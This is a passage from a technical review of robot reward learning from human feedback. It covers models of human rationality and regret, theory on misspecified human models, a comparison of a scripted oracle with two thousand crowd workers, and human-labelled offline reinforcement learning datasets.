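Both models give behaviour 2 a probability of 1/3 under reward 1. Under reward 2, model M gives it 1/3 and model N gives it 2/3. Behaviour 2 actually makes up two of the six demonstrations under reward 2, so M predicts the data better, making the full set of nine demonstrations four times as probable as N does. Behaviours 1 and 3 identify the reward under either model, so inference depends only on the three cases of behaviour 2. For each of these, M gives both rewards a probability of 1/2, so the correct rewards have a joint probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125. N gives reward 2 a probability of 2/3, which results in 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148, so N is better at inferring the rewards even though it is worse at predicting the demonstrations. High accuracy in predicting ratings,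 like that of CHARM, is therefore not enough to show that a model of people will help a robot learn the right reward.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), a later study outside robotics, found a similar loss of advantage. Methods for inferring a user's preferences looked useful with users simulated by a language model but brought no clear benefit with real participants.

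### Fitting β to real answers

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied how much it helps to measure β instead of assuming it. In a calibration phase, they gave the teacher a known reward function, collected some feedback, and chose the β that made that feedback most probable. They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person decides when to halt the robot. The same person can have a different β for each type because, for example, demonstrating with awkward controls is harder than picking the better of two clips.

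In simulations on small maps, the learner with a fitted β did almost as well as one that was given the true value. The usual default, β = 1, led to much worse rewards when the feedback was very noisy. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If a person picks an option that is worse by 1, a learner with β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 0.27 under the true reward, so the true reward remains plausible. With β = 5 the probability is 0.007, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. A low β does less harm because a teacher who never errs always picks the option with the highest reward, so the true reward still fits the answers as well as any other.

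Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β when the true value is unknown. But a low guess can hurt when the robot chooses which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, comparisons were highly reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations were close to random (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for all feedback underrated the comparisons and chose its questions badly.

They also tested mismatched teachers, whose demonstrations had one of three biases. A fitted β improved the results for short-sighted teachers and for those who focused on the most intense moment of an experience, but not for those who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. For all three, a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better than one with only a fitted β, a single number that can describe how often people err but not a consistent error in one direction.

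In a small check with human teachers, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately slippery. Fitting β on four of the reward functions improved learning from demonstrations on the fifth, and it helped even more when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. But participants could see the reward for each tile colour on the screen, and Ghosal and colleagues also showed them a running score while they demonstrated. The study therefore measured how well people carry out a goal they have been given. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may be difficult when researchers can't get a person to adopt a known reward.

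### Judging decisions instead of totals

Even with the right β, the Bradley–Terry model as robot researchers use it assumes that people add up the reward in each segment. Knox and colleagues dispute this. They describe one car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another escaping a crash with only a scrape. A teacher who adds up rewards prefers the first car because it has lost no reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

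They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (reward in the segment + V(end))

where V is the total reward that the best policy would earn from that point on. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) = −5. Two steps towards the goal earn −2 and leave V(end) = −3, for a regret of 0. Two steps away also earn −2, but leave V(end) = −7, for a regret of 4. The totals are equal, so the usual model predicts a coin flip. With regret in place of total reward and β = 1, the predicted chance of preferring the step towards the goal is 98%.

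To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught crowd workers a delivery game and asked them to compare short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 workers. They measured each model's average prediction penalty, using the same logarithmic penalty used in fitting a reward. The average penalty was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people actually gave. Regret describes people's answers better than total reward does, but it leaves most of the variation in them unexplained.

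Knox and colleagues also ran a matched test, in which each model learned from answers that it had generated itself. Over 100 random versions of the game, the regret model did better at every amount of data. Because each model had its own teacher, this result shows which kind of teacher is easier to learn from, but not which kind people resemble. The human data gave the same ranking. With about 90 human answers or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often, while with about 180 or more, both models always did. On this task, at least, the wrong model of people mattered mainly when data were scarce. The total-reward model also had help from a second batch of answers, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, its policies were worse than moving at random.

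### Teachers with wrong beliefs about the robot

Regret depends on what will happen next, so a person who judges by it needs correct beliefs about how the robot and its surroundings behave. Suppose a teacher wrongly believes that a robot will slip on blue tiles, and so prefers routes that avoid them. A learner built on the assumption that the teacher understands the robot will infer that the teacher dislikes blue tiles, and more answers will strengthen this mistaken inference.

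Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether people's feedback depends on such beliefs. In a randomized trial with 211 participants, they taught people how movement worked on a map, then changed that understanding with written instructions. They found that these beliefs influenced three kinds of feedback: choices between routes, corrections to a route, and decisions to switch the robot off. The effect also held when they changed how the map looked.

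The trial is much stronger evidence than a seven-person study that this problem is real, but it doesn't show how much worse a trained robot would become. It is also relevant to a failure that Ghosal and colleagues found. Fitting β did not help when they simulated optimism by changing the teacher's beliefs about what would happen next. A scripted teacher that reads the benchmark reward from the simulator has no beliefs about the robot, so a test with one can't reveal errors that come from mistaken beliefs.

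### Scores that disagree

A simulated test can mislead even with a realistic teacher if researchers choose the wrong score. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews the two most common kinds of score in studies of human–robot interaction. Parameter-based scores measure how close the learned reward function is to the true one. Reward-based scores, which include normalized return, measure how much true reward the robot earns when it acts on the learned function.

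In their example, a simulated user cares equally about how long a car's path is and how jerky the ride is, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Two learners estimate these weights differently. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show how much less reward each learner's path earns than the user's ideal path, for two different goals.

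| Estimate | Weights (length, jerk) | Alignment | Reward lost, first goal | Reward lost, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Estimates A and B score equally well on alignment. A is clearly better on the way to the first goal, but B is perfect on the way to the second and A is not. A researcher who tested with only one goal would be confident in a ranking that the other goal reverses, even though the user and the learned weights are the same for both.

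Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that an alignment just below 1 puts no limit on how much reward the robot loses, and that near-perfect reward in one setting guarantees nothing about reward in another. To see how often this matters, they drew random weights for a car, a driving simulator and a robot that serves drinks. The average correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between rewards in different settings was 0.44 for the car and 0.48 for the driving simulator, but 0.80 for the serving robot. They did not run any learning methods, which would probably produce estimates closer to the truth than random weights, so these averages may not apply to published comparisons. Still, testing a learned reward in several settings is an easy precaution.

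A third kind of score measures how well the learned reward predicts a teacher's answers to new questions. It can be computed without the true reward, so it works with real people. But it depends on which questions the researcher asks, and the car example shows that two learned rewards can be equally close to the truth and still lead to different behaviour.

### Using a mismatched teacher on purpose

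The simplest way to avoid testing a learner on answers from its own model is to generate the answers with a different model. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated demonstrators with several kinds of irrationality. It compared a learner that knew the type of irrationality with one that always assumed noisy but otherwise rational behaviour (β = 10). The wrong assumption impaired learning far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes the person considered both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

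The flawed teachers that Lee and colleagues built for B-Pref serve a similar purpose. But they all judge segments by summing rewards, with or without a discount, so they can't show what happens if people judge by regret.

Learners can also be wrong about the options a person had. Suppose a shop has run out of cashews and a customer buys peanuts. A robot that assumes cashews were available will infer that the customer prefers peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that some of these errors do much more harm than others. In the worst case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst option available and learns the opposite of the true reward. Designers who can't avoid a wrong assumption can favor the less harmful kind.

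Another approach is to make the robot learn less from a correction that is not a good way of achieving any goal it is considering. The effect is similar to lowering β for that one correction. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot arm used this approach to learn from people who pushed it onto a better path. This reduced unintended learning in a study with people physically present.

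A mismatched teacher tests only the mismatch the researcher thought of. Milli and Dragan's experiment shows how much this can matter. Their mixed population was a sensible guess at how people differ from the models, but the pedagogic robot still came out ahead.

### What theory can guarantee

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that small errors in a model of people can lead to large errors in the learned reward, so researchers cannot always rely on approximate models. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of only the exact actions in the demonstrations. Hong and colleagues note that real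 people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way.

They also proved a more hopeful result. It requires that the probabilities of actions change smoothly with the reward, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make that person switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

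The divergence measures how different the two sets of action probabilities are, and c describes how strongly the condition holds. A divergence of 0.01 limits the error to 0.02 if c = 1, and to 0.2 if c = 0.1. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so a better model of people lowers it. In simple maps and a spacecraft-landing game, small modelling errors did not produce large reward errors, including when the bias came from real human demonstrations.

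Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already set out which kinds of error each standard model can tolerate. The disagreement is mostly about how often the large errors occur. Hong and colleagues accept that they can occur but argue that natural human biases usually don't cause them, which is a claim about people that mathematics alone can't settle.

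Even the hopeful result limits only the error in the reward's parameters, while a robot designer needs the robot to behave well. Wilde and Alonso-Mora showed that nearly correct parameters can still produce bad behaviour. Hong and colleagues offer no guarantee about performance for the same reason, since in some environments a tiny difference in reward causes a large difference in what the robot does.

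### Bringing people closer to the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the mismatch by changing how people answer, without changing what they want, rather than by improving the model. They used the delivery game again, and tried to move people towards judging by either total reward or regret.

Some participants saw each segment's total reward or regret on the screen. This is possible only when the researcher already knows the reward, so it served as a proof of concept. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities before they began. For a third group, only the question changed. The standard question was which path they preferred. The total-reward version was which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret version was which path reflected "better decision-making".

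| Intervention | People per group | Answers moved towards total reward | Answers moved towards regret | Better learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes | Regret only |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No | Both |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly | Both |

If people can learn to answer as the model assumes, results from a matched simulated teacher become more relevant to them. But closer agreement didn't always improve learning. People trained to answer by total reward followed that model much more closely, yet the learner still did poorly with their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a flaw that Knox and colleagues had found in the model. Total-reward answers can't distinguish a reward for reaching the goal from a reward for avoiding it, even when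 people follow the model closely.

The practical evidence is also thin. Most groups had only nine or ten people, all the tasks were simple maps, and the researchers judged the improvement in learned rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test. Training people to use regret did not carry over to a different game, possibly because the calculation was tiring. People in that group found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned to add up rewards. In a version of the delivery game with random outcomes, a question meant to move people towards a third model significantly moved them towards regret instead, so the effect of even a single question is hard to predict.

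In the different game, regret fitted the answers of people with no special training better than total reward fitted the answers of people trained in it. It may therefore be easier to start from a model already close to how people judge than to train people to follow a more convenient one.

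## An oracle compared with two thousand crowd workers

How often an oracle and a crowd agree does not determine whether robots trained on their answers will perform equally well, so comparing the two requires training robots on both sets of answers. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) did this with the standard oracle and 2,033 crowd workers in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They criticize earlier human tests for being cursory, covering only the method the researchers were proposing, and revealing little about the labels.

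### The experiment

Metcalf and colleagues used Walker, the simulated two-legged robot from B-Pref, and three tasks: standing, walking and running. For each task, they trained one policy directly on the benchmark reward, one on the oracle's answers and one on the crowd's. Training lasted 500,000 steps. During the first 10,000, the robot moved at random and then tried out varied movements without any feedback. Ten rounds of questions followed, 20,000 steps apart. The last came at step 190,000, and training continued for the remaining 310,000 steps without new answers.

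In each round the crowd compared 200 pairs of clips, and 50 people judged each pair. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the crowd label. If the majority couldn't tell, the researchers dropped the pair. They dropped at most 27 pairs per round. The learner then used 100 of the remaining pairs. The oracle labeled a pair as a tie only if the two clips had exactly equal total rewards.

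The workers came from 46 countries and used an internal annotation platform, which paid them for each pair. They read a short description of the behaviour to look for. On average they judged 138 pairs each, and one person judged 1,897. That makes about 280,000 judgements, which would take 230 to 390 hours at the pace of Christiano's contractors.

Metcalf and colleagues calculate normalized return slightly differently from Lee and colleagues. They divide the policy's reward by the directly trained policy's reward at the same point in training, then average these ratios over a period. A value near 1 early in training may therefore mean only that both policies still perform poorly.

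| Task | After one round: crowd | After one round: oracle | Steps 0–190,000: crowd | Steps 0–190,000: oracle | Steps 190,000–500,000: crowd | Steps 190,000–500,000: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

### An early lead and a late gap

The first two columns come from a separate test. Before the first round, no policy had received any feedback, so the crowd and the oracle could judge the same clips for all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues fitted a reward model to each set of labels and trained policies on each model for 20,000 steps. The crowd's labels led to better policies on every task. The lead on running was small, but the test could hardly have shown a larger one, because a policy trained so briefly has presumably not learned to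 run even with the benchmark reward. For this comparison, the paper reports averages over ten repetitions but not how much the repetitions varied.

The early lead didn't last, and over the first 190,000 steps as a whole, the crowd and the oracle were within 0.02 of each other on every task. After the last round of questions, the oracle's policies moved ahead by 0.35 on standing, 0.11 on walking and 0.07 on running, while the crowd's standing policy hardly improved. The oracle's scores would therefore have predicted the crowd's almost exactly up to step 190,000, but badly for standing after that.

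Metcalf and colleagues also noticed a problem in the images that can't be seen in the scores, including the 0.80 on walking. In their example of the walking policy trained by the crowd, both of the robot's feet leave the ground, so it is running. In the example of the running policy, they couldn't tell whether both feet ever left the ground, and they suggest that the two behaviours may be swapped. Each of these is a single example.

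### How often people agreed

In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. These figures understate the agreement about which clip was better. The oracle gave no ties in this round, so every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch. If 20% of the crowd's labels for running were ties, for example, the two would have agreed on 58 of every 80 remaining pairs, or 72.5%. Agreement was also much higher than on the pen-manipulation datasets in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, where human labels contradicted the benchmark reward more than half the time.

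Running had the lowest match and also the smallest difference in performance. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labels don't need to agree closely for policies to perform alike. This is plausible, because Li and colleagues found that mistakes on similar segments do little harm. But the result for running is weak evidence for it, because the scores had so little room to differ. Metcalf and colleagues also conclude that the crowd's early lead is larger on easier tasks. But the lead was largest on walking, which they write elsewhere takes the robot longer to learn than standing.

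To measure how much the workers agreed with one another, they used Fleiss' κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − P_c) / (1 − P_c)

P is the chance that two people who judged the same pair of clips gave the same answer, averaged over all pairs. P_c is the chance that two answers would match if people ignored the clips and answered at random, in the same overall proportions. κ is 1 when a crowd is unanimous and 0 when it agrees no more than chance. Suppose 40% of all answers favour the first clip, 40% favour the second and 20% are ties. Then P_c = 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. With these proportions, two people agree 42% of the time when κ = 0.1 and 65% of the time when κ = 0.45.

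Across the three tasks, agreement among the workers (κ) rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. So the crowd's labels were most useful relative to the oracle's early on, when the workers agreed least.

That suggests disagreement isn't always a defect to remove. Metcalf and colleagues tested this on the first-round labels by training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random.

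| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

On standing and walking, random selection did clearly better than selecting for agreement. On running, the difference was within the normal variation. However, only about 30 of the 200 pairs had even moderate agreement, so most of the "most agreed" set were pairs that divided people. The two extreme sets also shared 27 pairs, because only 173 were usable. The experiment shows that this filter didn't help in the first round, but it provides little evidence about filtering later, when people agreed on many more pairs.

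### Why the crowd did better early

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to ties and weak preferences. At first, both clips usually show a robot flailing. A person can rate them equally bad, but the oracle has to prefer one, however small the difference. B-Pref's Equal teacher, which can label near-ties as equal, beat the oracle on Quadruped for the same reason.

Only part of this explanation could have affected the robot, because the learner received the majority label and not the vote count. It received ties, but a vote of 26 to 24 would have reached it as a definite preference. Relabeling the first-round pairs with the Equal teacher would test the explanation without requiring new human answers. If ties are what matters, this teacher should do about as well as the crowd.

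### Why the crowd did worse late

They attribute the late gap to people being unable to guide a robot that is already nearly right. When both clips show good walking, the oracle still detects a small difference in reward that a person can't see.

Other experiments confirm that people find close pairs difficult. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about choosing clearer questions, compared human labels with the benchmark reward for pairs whose total rewards differed by 500, 100 or 10. Labels matched the reward less often as the difference shrank. *CLARIFY* (2025) found the same for differences of 30, 10 and 1 on the walking task that Metcalf and colleagues used, and people also skipped more of the close pairs. In both papers the authors did the labelling, following instructions that closely mirrored the benchmark reward. For walking, they compared stability first, then speed,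 then posture. Such instructions leave little room for differences in taste, so the errors mostly reflect limits on what people can see.

People may also be fairly accurate on close pairs when they do pick a winner. *DAPPER* (2025), another method for asking clearer questions, found that participants who picked one were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity it tested.

Close pairs are hard to judge, but the crowd's answers don't clearly show that judging became harder as the robot improved. Agreement was highest in the final rounds and ties became slightly rarer overall, whereas harder judgments should have led to more disagreement or more ties. Metcalf and colleagues suggest at one point that the task became easier, perhaps because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. This is hard to reconcile with their main finding that it became more challenging. They also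 describe ties for walking and running inconsistently, as declining steadily until the last round in one passage and increasing after step 110,000 in another.

Agreement with the oracle is also inconclusive. It fell in the last two rounds for walking, as their explanation predicts, but rose slightly for running and for standing, the task with by far the largest gap.

For standing, a better explanation is that workers probably applied a different standard from the oracle's. By the eighth round, they agreed strongly with one another on most standing pairs, yet over the whole of training, standing had the lowest match with the oracle. *Residual Reward Models* describes something similar. Its five volunteers could see each segment's total reward above the clip, to help with doubtful cases. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower total because the other looked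 clumsy or indirect. If Metcalf's workers had a different idea of good standing, a robot that learned it would lose points, because the benchmark reward determines the final score.

Poor generalisation is another possible cause, since the gap opened only after the last question, while the policies were training on reward models that received no new answers. A policy that keeps improving reaches behaviour that nobody has judged, and Metcalf and colleagues suspect that the crowd's reward models generalised to it less well. But labels from any of the ten rounds could cause poor generalisation, so it doesn't show that the late answers were the bad ones. Because no questions follow step 190,000, the researchers could replace the crowd's labels from the last few rounds with the oracle's answers to the same questions, refit the reward model and repeat the final 310,000 steps. If the gap closed,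 the late labels would be responsible; otherwise, the cause would lie in the earlier ones.

Metcalf's crowd might also have fallen less far behind if the questions had been easier. They were about the pairs of segments on which several reward models disagreed most. Mu and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, this disagreement grows as the segments' true rewards get closer, so the rule tends to pick the pairs that people find hardest. On a running task with the same robot, they used a scripted teacher that guesses when two performances are nearly equal. It could distinguish only 24% of the pairs chosen by disagreement, against 46% of those chosen by their own method. In *CLARIFY*, human labels on the walking task matched the benchmark reward 67% of the time when the questions were chosen by disagreement and 87% when they were chosen by *CLARIFY*'s own rule.

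### Whether the oracle is good enough for development

Metcalf and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the results justify using synthetic labellers to develop methods and to test which parts of those methods matter. They are more cautious at the end of the paper, where they call the late gap "especially concerning" and warn that conclusions about performance with synthetic labellers may not generalise to people. They still expect conclusions drawn before the final round of feedback to hold.

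Researchers develop a method mostly by choosing between versions of it, so the oracle needs to rank those versions correctly. The experiment can't show whether it does, because every policy trained on feedback used the same learning method, PEBBLE with an addition called REED. REED trains the reward model to represent how the robot's actions change its situation. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) had reported a large advantage for it. With 50 labels, it matched existing approaches that had 500, and on two measures it recovered 83% and 66% of the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 38% and 21% without REED. The crowd study would have been a good chance to test whether this advantage holds with human labels. The researchers could still train a version without REED on the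 first-round labels, although later rounds would need new questions.

Replacing an oracle with a crowd may change the ranking of methods as well as their scores. A method might win with an oracle because it makes good use of tiny differences between good behaviours, and it could lose that advantage if the crowd's labels don't contain those differences. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports a related effect in an experiment with deliberately corrupted labels for a four-legged robot. As the share of wrong labels approached half, every method did worse, and the new method's lead over its rival shrank.

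Three smaller studies, which compared two methods with both kinds of teacher, are more reassuring:

- In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 16 people taught simulated robots to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. The new method, SDP, teaches the reward model that random behaviour is bad before asking any questions. It beat PEBBLE with people on both tasks. With simulated teachers, adding SDP to an existing method helped significantly in 23 of 36 comparisons and never did significant harm.
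- In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, the new method beat an older rating-based one with simulated ratings and with ratings from eight people.
- On the walking task in *CLARIFY*, the new method scored 796 and its rival 646 with a scripted teacher that skipped close pairs. With human labels the scores were 421 and 266. The order held although both scores fell sharply, partly because the human experiment used half as many labels.

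In each case, the researchers' own method won. Papers in which the new method wins with a simulated teacher but loses with people are probably less likely to appear, so these results may exaggerate how often both kinds of teacher rank methods in the same order. The results also provide little evidence about methods that perform almost equally well.

A robot at home would probably learn from one person rather than a crowd. If there are only two possible answers, both equally common, and all workers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.1 corresponds roughly to each worker picking the better clip 66% of the time, and a κ of 0.45 to 84%. If workers err independently, the majority of 50 workers at the lower accuracy is right about 99% of the time. A robot with one teacher would therefore receive much noisier labels than Metcalf's robot did, especially at the start, and might not show the early lead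 seen with the crowd.

Voting can't remove errors that most people share, and it can hide real differences in what people want. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), a method for learning from crowds, allows for groups of users with different objectives that nobody knows in advance. If 30 of 50 workers care most about stability and 20 about speed, a majority label favours stability whenever the two conflict. The resulting robot suits the larger group, and the majority labels don't show that the smaller one exists. Metcalf and colleagues knew only their workers' regions, so they couldn't check whether such groups existed.

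The small variation reported after the last round, between 0.03 and 0.05, doesn't measure differences between crowds. Each of the ten repetitions used 100 pairs drawn at random from those available, so any two repetitions shared at least half of their pairs on average. If most workers misunderstood what counts as running, all ten would contain the same mistake. Another crowd, or the same crowd with different instructions, could give results outside this range.

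There appears to be no published replication with a crowd of similar size. The closest later study, *Decomposition and Foresight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compared human and simulated teachers with 18 users, looking at how the teachers chose between clips and how the resulting agents behaved. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built their own system for learning from people, so their results can't show whether Metcalf's late gap would appear again with a new crowd.

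## Human-labelled datasets for robot learning benchmarks

Metcalf and colleagues needed new answers in every round because their robot kept producing new behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, a policy learns only from a fixed log of behaviour that another policy or a person recorded earlier. Every method can train on the same log, so people can label pairs of segments once and everyone can reuse their answers. Researchers can then compare two methods using exactly the same human teacher, a consistency that otherwise requires a scripted teacher.

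### Learning from a log

In offline reward learning, researchers fit a reward model to the labels and use it to assign a reward to every recorded step. An offline algorithm then trains a policy on the recorded steps and their rewards.

The policy can't test its estimates, so if it overestimates the value of an action that nobody recorded, nothing in the log will correct the error. Offline algorithms are therefore designed to treat unfamiliar actions cautiously. Three of these algorithms appear throughout this work. IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates values using only actions in the log. CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers its estimates for actions outside the log. TD3BC adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. "BC" stands for behaviour cloning, which means training a model to copy what someone did in recorded situations.

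Most of the logs come from a public collection called D4RL. Its locomotion tasks use the MuJoCo physics simulator and three robots: Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. A "medium" log comes from a partly trained policy, and a "medium-replay" log holds the experience such a policy gathered during training. A "medium-expert" log combines equal amounts of partly trained and expert behaviour. D4RL's scores differ slightly from normalized return:

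score = 100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches expert behaviour. The returns come from the benchmark reward, even when people supplied all the labels.

### Expert labels and a new model of judgement

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built some of the first widely reused sets of human labels for these logs. They wanted to test a model of how people judge clips. In the usual total-reward model, every moment counts equally and each reward depends only on what is happening at that moment. Theirs drops both assumptions:

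P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(W_A − W_B))), where W_A = Σ w_A(t) r_A(t)

The reward r_A(t) can depend on everything in segment A up to step t. The weight w_A(t) describes how much that step matters, and it can depend on the whole segment. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose a walker earns 1, 1 and −1 over three steps because it falls at the end, while another earns a steady 0.3 per step. The unweighted totals are 1 and 0.9, so the usual model rates the walker that fell slightly higher. If the fall has a weight of 3 and every other step has a weight of 1, the first walker's total drops to −1, well below the steady walker's. A transformer learns both the rewards and the weights from the labels, and the policy then trains on the rewards alone.

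The paper's authors labelled the pairs themselves, with between 100 and 500 for most tasks and 1,000 for the larger of two mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross. They report that most sets took no more than ten minutes, which seems too short because labelling 500 pairs in that time leaves 1.2 seconds for each, and every clip lasted three seconds.

Kim and colleagues trained three reward models on the same human labels, and again on labels from an error-free scripted teacher. One model is a simple network that uses only the current time step, and another is a memory network that also uses past steps but weights every step equally. Each result is an average of eight runs with IQL, and the robot-arm figures are success rates.

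| Tasks | Teacher | Simple network | Memory network | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

In the mazes and with the robot arm, the three models rank in the same order whether the labels come from a script or from people. On locomotion, the memory network scores highest with scripted labels, but Preference Transformer scores highest with human labels. Its lead over the simple network grows from half a point to 21, so a researcher with only scripted labels might have concluded that Preference Transformer was hardly worth using.

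However, the winner on locomotion changes between teachers only because of one dataset, Hopper medium-expert. With scripted labels on that dataset, Preference Transformer scored 39 and the memory network 86, with spreads between runs of 29 and 38 points. Without it, Preference Transformer comes first and the simple network last with both scripted and human teachers. Human labels still hurt the two older models much more than they hurt Preference Transformer.

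Kim and colleagues also compared the human labels with the script's and found that they often disagreed on every task. They attribute this to the script not accounting for events such as falls. In one of their examples, the script picks a four-legged robot that is closer to the goal, even though it has flipped over. But some of the disagreement comes from the written rules that the labellers followed. For Walker2d, the rules rank a clip of a robot about to fall below one of a robot walking normally, even if the first robot travelled further. The benchmark reward adds up forward speed, a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for effort, so enough speed can outweigh a stumble. Labellers who followed the rules would therefore sometimes contradict the script, whatever their own preferences.

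### Reusing the labels

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, reused these labels for Hopper, Walker2d and a robot hand that turns a pen. They labelled new pairs for HalfCheetah themselves. Their method, DPPO, has no reward model. It measures how far the policy's actions are, on average, from the recorded actions in each clip, and trains the policy to be closer to the preferred clip than to the rejected one. The distance to the rejected clip counts for less, so a policy's score falls if it moves away from both. A second network, trained on the human labels, predicts labels for the rest of the log.

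With human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 on locomotion, while Preference Transformer averaged 67.8 with IQL and 62.2 with CQL. When An and colleagues switched to scripted labels, the results for DPPO and the IQL version stayed similar, but the CQL version did much worse. They conclude that human and scripted labels are not interchangeable. Still, the three methods ranked in the same order with both kinds of labels, so testing with scripted labels alone would have identified the same best method.

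With shared labels, researchers can also see how much results vary between laboratories. On Hopper's medium-replay log, Kim and colleagues reported a score of 84.5 for Preference Transformer with IQL. An and colleagues used the same human labels and the published code and got 59.7, with a spread of 26 points between runs. The 25-point difference between the two laboratories' scores is larger than many of the differences between human and scripted teachers.

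### A hundred workers and thirty datasets

Labels from a paper's own authors reveal little about people who don't know the field. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) therefore hired about 100 crowd workers aged 18 to 45, from many professions and with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The 30 resulting datasets cover robots, mazes, video games and simulated driving, and nearly all have 2,000 labelled pairs each.

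Workers received a description of the task and rules for judging it, along with five examples that the authors had labelled and explained in detail. Those who labelled video games also had to play the game for at least ten minutes. The authors mixed in a small number of pairs with expert answers and discarded labels when accuracy on those pairs fell below a threshold. They also looked for common problems during labelling and rewrote the task descriptions to address them.

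To test this procedure, experts labelled 300 segments from a task in which a car turns left at a junction. Five workers then labelled 100 each under three conditions: with the description alone, with the examples added, and with the filter added as well. Agreement with the experts rose with each addition and reached 98%.

This is impressive, but the rules left the workers little room to disagree. A car that reaches the finish beats one that doesn't, and a car that stays on the road without colliding beats one that fails to. If neither rule decides, the faster car wins, unless the average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. Workers who follow these rules are measuring the driving more than they are expressing a preference. The filter also removes labels that disagree with the authors, so these datasets, like the answers of Christiano's contractors, mostly show how well people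 apply someone else's standard.

### A different winner on the locomotion tasks

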